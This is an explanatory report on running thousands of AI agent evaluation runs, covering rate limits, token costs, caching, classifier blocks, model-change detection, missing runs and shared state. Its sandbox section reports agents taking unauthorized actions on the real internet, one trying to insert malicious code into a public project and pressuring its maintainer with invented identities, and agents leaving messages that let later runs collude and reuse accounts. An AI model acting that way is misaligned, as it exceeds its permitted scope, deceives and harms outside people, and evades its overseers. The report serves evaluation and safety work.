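For claims about agents in general, they recommend spreading tasks over several benchmarks. Using nine benchmarks instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raises the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

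To measure what a model can do at its best, an evaluator should try many setups with a few runs each and keep the most successful one, rather than average over them, since an attacker will use the scaffold that works. The chosen setup's score will be too high on average, because luck probably helped it win. If ten setups were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score would be about 2.3 points too high on average. Scoring the chosen setup only on fresh runs removes this bias.

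## What limits the number of runs through a commercial interface?

Evaluators who use a model through a commercial endpoint can make only as many runs as the provider's rate limits and their own budget and computers allow. Ten thousand ordinary coding runs might take seven hours to three days and cost about $1,000 to $23,000. Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to arrange, because the provider may block the prompts and the evaluator has to keep the model from doing real harm.

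### Planning 10,000 runs

Running a coding agent 20 times on each of 500 tasks takes 10,000 runs. The 60,000 coding runs by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls each. At that rate, 10,000 runs would use about 4.26 billion tokens.

Most of those tokens are repeated text, because the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every step. Suppose the first prompt has 3,000 tokens and each of 31 steps adds 700, of which the model writes 240 and the tools return 460. The scaffold sends 3,000 tokens at the first step, 3,700 at the second and 24,000 at the last. With K steps, a first prompt of c tokens and d new tokens per step, the total input is

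$$Kc + d\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

which here comes to 418,500 tokens. The model's own writing adds 7,440, for a total of almost 426,000, although the finished conversation is only 24,700 tokens long. The study's average presumably includes this repeated text, because none of its three models can hold a conversation of 426,000 tokens.

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so token use rises faster than the length of the run. A 62-step run would need 3.6 times as many input tokens as a 31-step run.

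### Requests and tokens per minute

Providers limit how fast a customer can use a model. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, the company caps requests and tokens, per minute and per day, and whichever cap a customer reaches first applies. Twenty requests of 100 tokens each would use up a limit of 20 requests per minute, even if the token limit were 150,000. Short questions can therefore reach the request limit first, while agents usually reach the token limit first because their prompts are long.

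The table shows how long 10,000 runs would take at two token limits if the team used its full allowance continuously. The limits are examples, because actual limits vary by customer and model.

| Type of run | Tokens per run | At 1 million tokens a minute | At 10 million tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks in the 60,000-run study | 426,000 | 71 hours | 7 hours |
| Flight-delay task, pi with GLM-5.3 | 6 million | 41 days | 4 days |
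| Hacking tasks that use AISI's full budget of 50 million | 50 million | 347 days | 35 days |

Customers who increase their traffic too quickly can get errors even when they are within their limits. Once traffic reaches 1 million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises raising it by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A team that followed this advice would take 90 minutes to get from 1 million to 10 million tokens a minute, and the coding runs would take about eight hours instead of seven.

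The scaffold's cap on reply length matters more. OpenAI counts each request as the larger of its estimated length and the longest reply the customer allows. The average request in the example has 13,500 tokens, but if the scaffold allows replies of up to 32,000 tokens, every request counts as 32,000. The 310,000 requests then use 9.9 billion tokens of the allowance, and the evaluation takes 16.5 hours, although the model's replies average 240 tokens. A lower cap would save time, but too low a cap would cut off long replies and could cause otherwise successful runs to fail.

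Rejected requests also count toward the limit, so a scaffold that immediately resends them makes the congestion worse. OpenAI recommends waiting at least as long as the error message specifies, plus a small random delay so that many runs don't retry at the same moment. It also warns about nested retry loops. If the scaffold and the software library beneath it each try a request five times, one failing request becomes 25. The scaffold should record when a run ended because of a rate limit, since counting such a run as the model's failure would bias the score.

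The limits apply to a whole organization and to each project within it, so colleagues working on something else may use up the same allowance. The models in some families also share one limit. A team that compares two models from such a family needs 20,000 runs and can't finish sooner by running both at once.

OpenAI raises its rate limits as customers spend more. It also caps monthly use at $500 for a customer who has paid $50, $5,000 for one who has paid $250 and $200,000 for one who has paid $1,000. Large customers can reserve capacity on some models. OpenAI says it uses rate limits to prevent abuse, share capacity fairly and keep its servers from being overloaded. An evaluation that sends hundreds of requests a minute for hours puts an unusual load on a service.

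The token limit also determines how many runs a team must keep in progress to use its full allowance. At 10 million tokens a minute, about 23 runs finish every minute. If each takes ten minutes, about 235 must be under way at once, each with its own working copy of the code. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave each run of their flight-delay task four processor cores and ran four at a time on a 16-core machine. At four runs per machine, 235 runs would need 59 machines. A team with fewer machines may never reach its token limit.

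### Why batch processing doesn't suit agents

Some providers, including OpenAI, also accept large batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer and process them when they have spare capacity. OpenAI's batches don't count toward the customer's ordinary per-minute limits. They have a separate limit on the number of input tokens queued for each model, and tokens stop counting once their batch is complete.

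Batches work well for single-answer questions because no request depends on another. If the team asks 500 questions 20 times each, all 10,000 requests are ready at the start. Suppose a provider charges half price for batches and promises results within 24 hours. The team could run its whole evaluation on those terms, as long as the queue had room.

An agent's second request contains the result of its first command, so it can't join the queue until the first reply comes back. The team could submit all 10,000 first steps in one batch, execute the commands and then submit all the second steps. But a 31-step evaluation would need 31 batches, which could take a month at 24 hours each. Every run's working environment would have to stay available throughout, and the last batch would put 240 million input tokens in the queue.

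Batches are still useful after the agents have finished, because another model can score or search each transcript independently and nobody needs the results within seconds.

### What 10,000 runs cost

Providers usually charge separately for input and output tokens. The token counts and list-price costs in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka imply that GLM-5.3 costs about $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, one of the example's 31-step runs costs about 59 cents for input and only 3 cents for output, because it produces so few output tokens.

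Prompt caching can cut most of the input cost. The model processes every token in a prompt before it writes a reply. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the server can reuse its stored results for that text and process only the new part. In the example, 394,500 of the 418,500 input tokens repeat text from the previous request, so a perfect cache would cover 94% of the input.

The table compares GLM-5.3 with a hypothetical model that costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. It assumes cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price.

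| 10,000 runs | Without a cache | With 94% of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | $6,200 | $1,200 |
| Hypothetical expensive model | $22,800 | $5,000 |

Caching lowers the bill but may not speed up the evaluation. OpenAI estimates a request's length from its number of characters, which suggests that cached text still counts toward the rate limit.

A cache can fail, and raise the cost of each run, without affecting the agent's answers. In the study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the same job cost an average of $0.08 per run with the scaffold pi and $1.86 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both used DeepSeek V4 Flash through the hosting service Ollama Cloud. The cache covered 97% to 98% of pi's input but only 2% to 11% of Claude Code's. With pi's cache share, Claude Code would have cost $0.20 per run, so the cache accounts for about a ninefold difference in cost. Claude Code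 also used more tokens, which accounts for the rest. At these rates, 10,000 runs would cost $800 with pi and $18,600 with Claude Code.

These averages come from only three runs per agent, and the researchers calculated them from published prices because they had paid for flat-rate plans. But the individual requests clearly show the cache failure. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, none of Claude Code's 338 requests reused more than half of its prompt, while 296 of 303 did with the newer V4.1 Flash on the same service. The problem therefore didn't come from Claude Code alone, and the researchers didn't establish its cause. They noted that scaffolds which summarize or rewrite earlier parts of a conversation change the text that the cache has to match, so a method that saves tokens could still raise the bill.

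Cost also varies between identical runs. Three runs with the Hermes scaffold cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09. Across 25 pairings of scaffold and model, the most expensive of three runs typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. A budget based on a few runs can therefore be far off. If the standard deviation of the cost equals its average, 100 runs are enough to estimate the average to within about 20%.

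The choice of model usually affects cost the most. The study's 312 runs with two small models would have cost about $240 at list prices without a cache discount, while its 156 runs with GLM-5.3 would have cost about $1,480. These figures exclude reasoning tokens, which made up about a third of the two small models' output. For harder work, AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens averaged about $10 each, so 10,000 would cost about $100,000.

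Flat-rate plans still limit the number of runs because they have quotas. In the flight-delay study, a quota stopped a planned set of runs after eight.

An evaluator can save money by making fewer runs where the answer is already clear. AISI has released a program called optstop, which keeps running a task while its estimate is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. Measuring a task's success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 runs if the rate is 50%, but about 35 if it is 90%. However, stopping early on tasks that merely look stable can bias the average.

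### Refusals and blocked requests

So far, the example has involved harmless coding tasks. If the team instead tests whether a model can break into a computer network, the model may refuse, or a classifier (a separate program that looks for signs of misuse) may block the request. Classifiers can also block prompts unrelated to misuse, as Anthropic's did in the RareTrap study.

Long runs are especially vulnerable to a classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000 and a block ends the run, it will interrupt about 3% of 31-step runs and 26% of 300-step runs. Evaluators can't fix this by repeating the runs, because longer runs, which often involve the harder tasks, will still be interrupted more often.

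The filter's blocks belong in a measurement of what the public can do with the product. But they hide what the underlying model can do, which matters if someone later bypasses the filter or steals the model. Some outside cybersecurity tests therefore use special configurations with lowered safeguards (OpenAI, 2026).

Ordinary customers don't get those configurations. Providers have good reason to be careful, since an evaluator's test prompts may look just like an attacker's, and a promise to use the answers only for research is hard to check. As a result, the organizations best placed to repeat a published test of dangerous abilities are often the few that already have special access.

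### Who gets special access

Governments have obtained access through voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI models. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. This access helped CAISI understand the system before attacking the released version. CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents, in an attack that succeeded about half the time.

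CAISI at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. Further analysis, helped by knowledge of the system, showed how to get past them. Repeating the first attempt more times would probably not have helped.

Voluntary access can also disappear. Anthropic gave no organization outside the United States access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release on September 1, 2026, according to a letter from AISI's director that appears in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to anonymous sources in a Politico report cited by ITPro. Neither company had confirmed the request. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

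The US government then reportedly reversed this request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that American developers may again give AISI early access. The reversal came within about three weeks of the request, which is short compared with the time needed to plan, run and check a large evaluation.

Access doesn't guarantee that the results will be published, either. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing models internally. An unpublished evaluation might still inform officials, but outside researchers can't check how many runs it used or how it counted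 failures.

Developers also have security reasons to limit access. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, studied how developers give outside evaluators access to their models. In Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, one of the researchers warns of leaked intellectual property, tampering with models and exploitation by state-sponsored hackers, and says these risks are poorly mapped and lack adequate standards. Common security standards could make it easier for developers to admit more evaluators, because they would know what protections to expect from each.

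Even when an evaluator publishes everything, others may not be able to repeat the work, because a developer can withdraw a model or never release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. An evaluator who expects to lose access should do the necessary repeat runs while the model is available, and keep the full transcripts so that others can at least rescore them.

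### The sandbox and AISI's pause

Agents that execute commands need a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. For ordinary coding tasks, the sandbox mainly keeps runs from damaging the evaluator's computers or influencing each other. In tests of hacking ability, it also has to protect other people's computers.

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorized actions on the real internet, aimed at real people and organizations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and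 AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't broken out of the sandbox. The access gave them the tools a real attacker would have. AISI had also switched off the developers' safety classifiers. Both choices were common in such tests because they help measure a model's full ability. AISI acknowledged that it hadn't reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

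Mistakes in the task may have contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models toward riskier methods, but the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

Access to the open internet also let some runs affect others, even though each run had a new conversation and a fresh machine. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

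The unauthorized actions began on July 25, but AISI discovered them only on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs within an hour. At 23 runs a minute, as in the coding example, an evaluation would complete almost 100,000 runs in three days. A team that runs agents on that scale needs monitoring that can stop them as they act.

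AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response. On October 1, it announced in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had completed a first phase of security work and could resume most of its evaluation activity. It had made the three changes it had promised in August:

- It tightened its controls on internet access. Evaluators now have to justify giving agents access, which had been the default in its cyber tests.
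- It added monitoring that watches an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- It reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. The plan included more checks that tasks are correctly specified and that agents can solve them by the intended route.

These changes make testing safer but may affect the results. An agent that can't freely download tools may solve fewer tasks, so AISI would need to run an older model in the new environment before comparing a new model's score with earlier ones.

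Anthropic also paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks after its models reached real systems during evaluations, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It resumed them after building a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This protection is valuable, but false alarms would reduce the data collected. One false alarm in 10,000 tool calls would end about 31 of the 10,000 runs in the coding example.

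OpenAI now trains its frontier models in restricted environments inside virtual machines, and the whole group of computers has no live internet access. Teams of its strongest models then try to escape or to communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These tests are worth repeating with each stronger model, since it may escape a sandbox that held the previous one.

### Reading the transcripts

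Storing the coding example's transcripts would be much easier than reading them. At about four characters per token, each 24,700-token conversation takes up 100 kilobytes, so 10,000 of them fit in one gigabyte. Each transcript is roughly 18,500 words long and would take a person more than an hour to read, so reading all 10,000 would take about 12,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work.

A model can do the first reading. One pass through all 10,000 transcripts would take about 250 million input tokens and cost around $350 at GLM-5.3's prices. AISI has released Inspect Scout, which analyzes transcripts, and Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did, choose what to investigate and check their interpretation against the record. After the July incident, AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading for all 122 runs.

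People still have to check what the scanner finds and what it misses. If it flags 2% of the 10,000 transcripts, experts will need about 250 hours to read the flagged ones. They should also read a random sample of the rest. If they read 300 and find no missed cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of missed cases among the unflagged transcripts, but reading them takes another 370 hours. At $50 an hour, the two checks would cost about $31,000, more than any of the totals for model use in the coding example.

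A sensible first step is to run about 100 trials and read them closely. At 10 million tokens a minute, 100 coding runs use less than five minutes of the allowance. They give the team a usable estimate of the cost and show whether the cache works and how often the provider blocks a request. They are much less informative about rare accidents. If no agent does anything dangerous in 100 runs, the true rate could still be 3%, which would mean about 300 dangerous runs in the full evaluation. The monitoring therefore has to be in place before the team scales up, even if the trial goes perfectly.

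## When do a thousand runs carry less information than a thousand?

A thousand runs carry less information than a thousand independent runs when something affects many of them at once, such as a server fault, a model update or a file left over from an earlier run. Ten batches of 100 runs can carry less information than 200 independent runs if the results within each batch are even slightly correlated. Separately, leaving out or repeating interrupted runs can shift the score.

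### Runs that share their luck

Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 runs of one task over ten days, 100 a day. If the provider's servers work better on some days than on others, runs from the same day will tend to succeed or fail together. Let m be the number of runs in a batch and ρ the correlation between the results of any two of them. Each run adds its own variance, σ², to the batch's total, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ². The variance of the total is then

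$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The factor in brackets is called the design effect. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.05, it is 5.95, so the 1,000 runs carry about as much information as 168 independent ones (1,000/5.95). At a success rate of 50%, the 95% interval extends 7.6 percentage points either way instead of 3.1. The same factor widened the intervals for AISI's rule-breaking rates, where each batch was a set of runs on one task.

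Even with a correlation of only 0.05, a day's true success rate typically differs from the long-run average by 11 percentage points when that average is 50%. The table shows how much information 1,000 runs carry at several correlations.

| Correlation (ρ) | Typical daily shift in success rate | Ten batches of 100 | 100 batches of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 5 points | 503 | 917 |
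| 0.05 | 11 points | 168 | 690 |
| 0.2 | 22 points | 48 | 357 |

Adding more runs per day soon provides little extra information. If the correlation between runs on the same day is 0.05, ten days of runs carry no more information than 10/0.05 = 200 independent runs, however many the evaluator makes each day.

A thousand runs in a single afternoon would be worth only about 20 as evidence of how the model performs over the following months. The evaluator couldn't detect this from that afternoon's data, because the runs form a single batch and measuring how much batches differ takes at least two. With more batches, the evaluator can average each one and calculate the standard error from those averages, as with clusters of tasks.

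### When the served model changes

Some model names refer to a fixed version and often include a date, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". Others refer to whichever version the provider currently recommends, which can change at any time. An evaluator who uses one of these names for a month may therefore average the results of two different models.

Even a model name with a version number can come to refer to a different model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that on January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI announced the switch in its public changelog, but an evaluator who didn't read the changelog could have missed it.

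The servers running a fixed model version can also change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first, which began on August 5, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share on August 29, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third could make the software discard the most likely next token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

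The first fault was also likely to affect several requests in the same conversation, because follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server. If each request had been routed independently, about 22% of 31-request runs would have included at least one misrouted request, even at the early rate of 0.8%. This "sticky" routing affected fewer runs, but an affected run could stay misrouted from its first misrouted request to the end.

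Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem because, the company says, they were too noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. As a rough example, suppose a fault affects 16% of runs and lowers their success rate from 60% to 40%. The overall score falls by 3.2 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes over a benchmark, that drop is only about 1.5 standard errors when one pass before the fault is compared with one pass during it, so it could easily be mistaken for noise.

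The scaffold can change while the model and its servers stay the same. Users complained about the quality of Claude Code for six weeks in spring 2026, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), one change, on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Simon Willison's link post (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of another. From March 26, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after an idle hour, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by April 20. An evaluator who ran the same dated model through Claude Code in February and again in April could have mistaken the effects of these changes for a change in the model.

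### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An outsider can't inspect the model behind an endpoint but can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The user sends the same prompts to both endpoints many times and measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same character. If both endpoints serve the same model in the same way, an answer from one should be as similar to an answer from the other as two answers from a single endpoint are to each other. The test therefore calculates

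$$D = S_{AA} + S_{BB} - 2S_{AB}$$

where S_AA and S_BB are the average similarities within each endpoint's answers and S_AB is the average similarity between them. A value well above zero suggests a difference. To find out whether chance could explain it, the user can pool the answers, divide them at random into two groups and recalculate D, then repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a D at least as large as the original.

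In simulations with an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test's median detection rate was 77% for models that the researchers had altered, either by storing their weights less precisely or by adding a hidden watermark to their text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports a detection rate below 20% for smaller models with less precise weights, and usually close to 5%, the false alarm rate. The test also sometimes found large differences between copies of the same model, apparently because they ran on different software. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, and finding one doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model.

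If the weights are public, an auditor can run a trusted copy and check the endpoint's answers against the copy's probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes one such test, which takes one answer per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from the local copy. It then ranks the endpoint's tokens by their probability under the copy. If the models match, these ranks should be spread evenly. This doesn't work for closed models, because the auditor has no copy to run.

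Later tests are cheap enough to repeat every hour or day. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely first tokens of its reply. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares their averages before and after a possible change. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. However, only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

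The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, for a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, a two-month evaluation has about a 13% chance of including one. But the rate varied widely, from 2.2 a year at the hosting company Fireworks to zero across OpenAI's 19 endpoints. None of the four companies they contacted confirmed a particular change, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

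The border-input test of 2026 detects model changes using only the text of the answers. It uses short inputs for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so identical requests at temperature 0 produce both. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, after which only one of the tokens appears. Chauvin and colleagues sampled up to five such inputs per endpoint, 50 times each as a reference and then three times each per day. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. Providers directly confirmed only the Mistral redirect.

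The latest version is also the easiest to follow. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test resellers that pass requests on to other companies' models. They repeatedly ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, because different models favor different options. Suppose a trusted endpoint answers "7" 600 times in 1,000, "3" 250 times and something else 150 times, while the reseller's endpoint gives 20, 20 and 10 in 50 replies. Pooling all 1,050 replies gives the counts to expect if both serve the same model, which for the reseller are about 29.5, 12.9 and 7.6. The chi-squared statistic adds up the differences over all six counts:

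$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

The test statistic here is 8.2, which gives a p-value of 1.7%. The full test uses five questions with 50 replies each and combines the five p-values, giving the most weight to the strongest evidence. Missing and malformed replies form their own category, so they also count as evidence.

For the four models in the cost analysis, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and its 250 requests cost 0.3 to 5 cents. But a different system prompt or other setting can also trigger the test, and the result doesn't show the cause. A dishonest reseller that recognized the questions could also pass by sending them to the genuine model.

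### One open-weight model from several providers

Anyone can host an open-weight model, so several companies often sell access to the same one. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test had a false-alarm rate of at most 1% per endpoint, so chance alone would flag fewer than one on average.

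Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Its answers also seemed to vary less than those from Meta's weights, although the researchers had requested the same temperature from both. Such a difference could change pass@k even if average accuracy stayed the same.

Such differences often come from quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so the model needs less memory and costs less to run. Providers may also add watermarks or implement settings such as temperature incorrectly. The test can't distinguish these causes, and only two of the nine providers disclosed any practice that would alter the answers.

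A difference in wording doesn't always affect the score. On HumanEval's programming problems, pairs of endpoints with less similar answers tended to differ more in accuracy, but the similarity measure explained only 39% of the variation in those gaps. To find out how much the choice of provider matters for a particular benchmark, an evaluator has to run it with more than one provider.

Agents add another possible source of error. The serving software has to recognize tool calls in the model's text and pass them to the scaffold in the right format. If it garbles some calls, the agent will fail tasks that the model could have solved. The tests by Gao and colleagues, Chauvin and colleagues, and Miao and colleagues could miss this fault because they use ordinary text, so it makes sense to count malformed tool calls separately for each provider.

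The platform used to access a closed model can matter too. The routing fault in Anthropic's 2025 incident affected few requests made through third-party cloud platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

### Missing runs

Long runs are more likely to time out or hit a rate limit, and models are more likely to refuse sensitive tasks. The missing runs are therefore not a random sample.

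Suppose an evaluator runs a short task and a long task 50 times each. All the short runs finish, and 40 succeed. Only 30 of the long runs finish, and 12 of those succeed. The other 20 end in a timeout, an error or a refusal. These 100 runs give three different success rates.

| Rule for the 20 interrupted runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 52/100 | 52% |
| Leave them out | 52/80 | 65% |
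| Leave them out, but weight the two tasks equally | (80% + 40%)/2 | 60% |

Leaving out the interrupted runs gives the highest rate because they were all attempts at the harder task. Equal weighting corrects for that, but it assumes that the interrupted runs would have succeeded as often as the completed ones. Without that assumption, the evaluator can say only that the rate would have been between 52% (if all 20 had failed) and 72% (if all 20 had succeeded).

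Repeating the interrupted runs until they finish would also give 60% on average under the same assumption. But the assumption is often wrong for timeouts, because a model that is stuck takes longer. In an extreme case, a model solves a task quickly in half of its runs and gets stuck until the time limit in the rest. If the evaluator repeats every run that times out until it finishes, the recorded success rate will be 100%.

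How to treat a stopped run depends on why it stopped. After a rate-limit error, the scaffold can continue the same run. A timeout is a failure if the time limit is part of the task. A refusal, like a blocked request, counts against the product but not the underlying model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, which reviews 164 scholarly works, concludes that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.

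Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka counted a run as a failure if they couldn't score its finished program. This happened in four of the 156 runs with GLM-5.3, the larger model. They also reported how many runs produced a usable program within the rules: 144 of 156 for GLM-5.3 and 150 of 156 for the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22), but a comparison of average scores among usable programs would not have shown it at all.

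The paper also reports its main results under four criteria for excluding runs that broke the task's data rules, so readers can see which conclusions depend on the exclusions. The typical standard deviation within a pairing ranged from 0.0107 to 0.0133 across the four.

### Shared state

Runs also aren't independent if one can influence another. A provider or scaffold may store complete answers and return them when it receives the same prompt again. In 2024, Fireworks disclosed that it used semantic caching, which can reuse an answer for a similar prompt. If an evaluator asks 100 questions ten times each and the cache returns the first answer every time, the 1,000 results contain only 100 independent ones. In the formula, m is 10 and ρ is 1, so the design effect is 10. Prompt caching doesn't cause this problem, because the model still writes a new answer.

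Environments that carry over from one run to the next can be a bigger problem, because they can change the success rate as well as the precision. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a task, but the first successful run leaves its solution where every later run finds and copies it. Over 100 runs, the model will succeed about 81% of the time on average. In 2026, evaluators discovered that agents in some evaluations had used material from earlier runs.

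A fresh environment for every run prevents most leaks between runs, provided the agents can't reach any shared storage outside it. Recording the order of the runs helps detect the rest. If the success rate jumps after the first success, or if separate runs contain identical long passages, the evaluator should look for a leak before calculating any interval.

### Spreading the runs over time

An evaluator who tests one model on Monday and another on Tuesday can't separate the difference between the models from the difference between the days. With 500 runs each and success rates near 50%, random variation between runs gives the measured difference a standard error of 3.2 points. If daily success rates also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error rises to 7.7, and more runs on those two days can't bring it below 7.1.

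The remedy is to interleave the two models' runs in random order, so that both have runs throughout the study. A problem that affects both equally then cancels out of the comparison. If the models come from different providers, their performance may vary separately from day to day, so the evaluator also needs to spread the runs over more days.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka followed part of this advice. Within each main set of runs, every machine ran every pairing of scaffold and model, so a slow machine couldn't put one pairing at a disadvantage. But they ran GLM-5.3 a day after GLM-5.3 Flash, and they couldn't record which build of each model the hosting service used, so a change at the service could have contributed to the larger model's lead of 0.0091. The first and second halves of the GLM-5.3 runs had the same average to four decimal places, and the lead was similar, at 0.0075, in an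 earlier set of runs where the two models overlapped in time. Both results make a change at the service an unlikely explanation, though the earlier comparison was of only eight runs against nine.

Repeating a fixed set of control tasks throughout the study can reveal larger changes. With 100 control runs a day on a task with a 50% success rate, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 20 points between two days, but will usually miss one of 5 points. Cost can also limit how long control runs continue. Chauvin and colleagues report that one project, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

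Endpoint tests cost less than control tasks and detect much smaller changes, but they don't show how much a change affects the score. An evaluator can run a daily endpoint test to find the date of a change and use control tasks to estimate its effect. If the test finds a change halfway through the runs, the evaluator should report the two halves separately instead of averaging them.

Each run's record should include the time, provider, exact model name, scaffold version and every setting, including those left at their defaults, because defaults can change. Someone who had explicitly set the reasoning effort in Claude Code, for example, would presumably have avoided the March 4 change.

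Before starting an evaluation, evaluators should also decide how to treat interrupted runs. In the example with 20 interrupted runs, someone who chose the rule afterward could reasonably defend reporting 52%, 60% or 65%.
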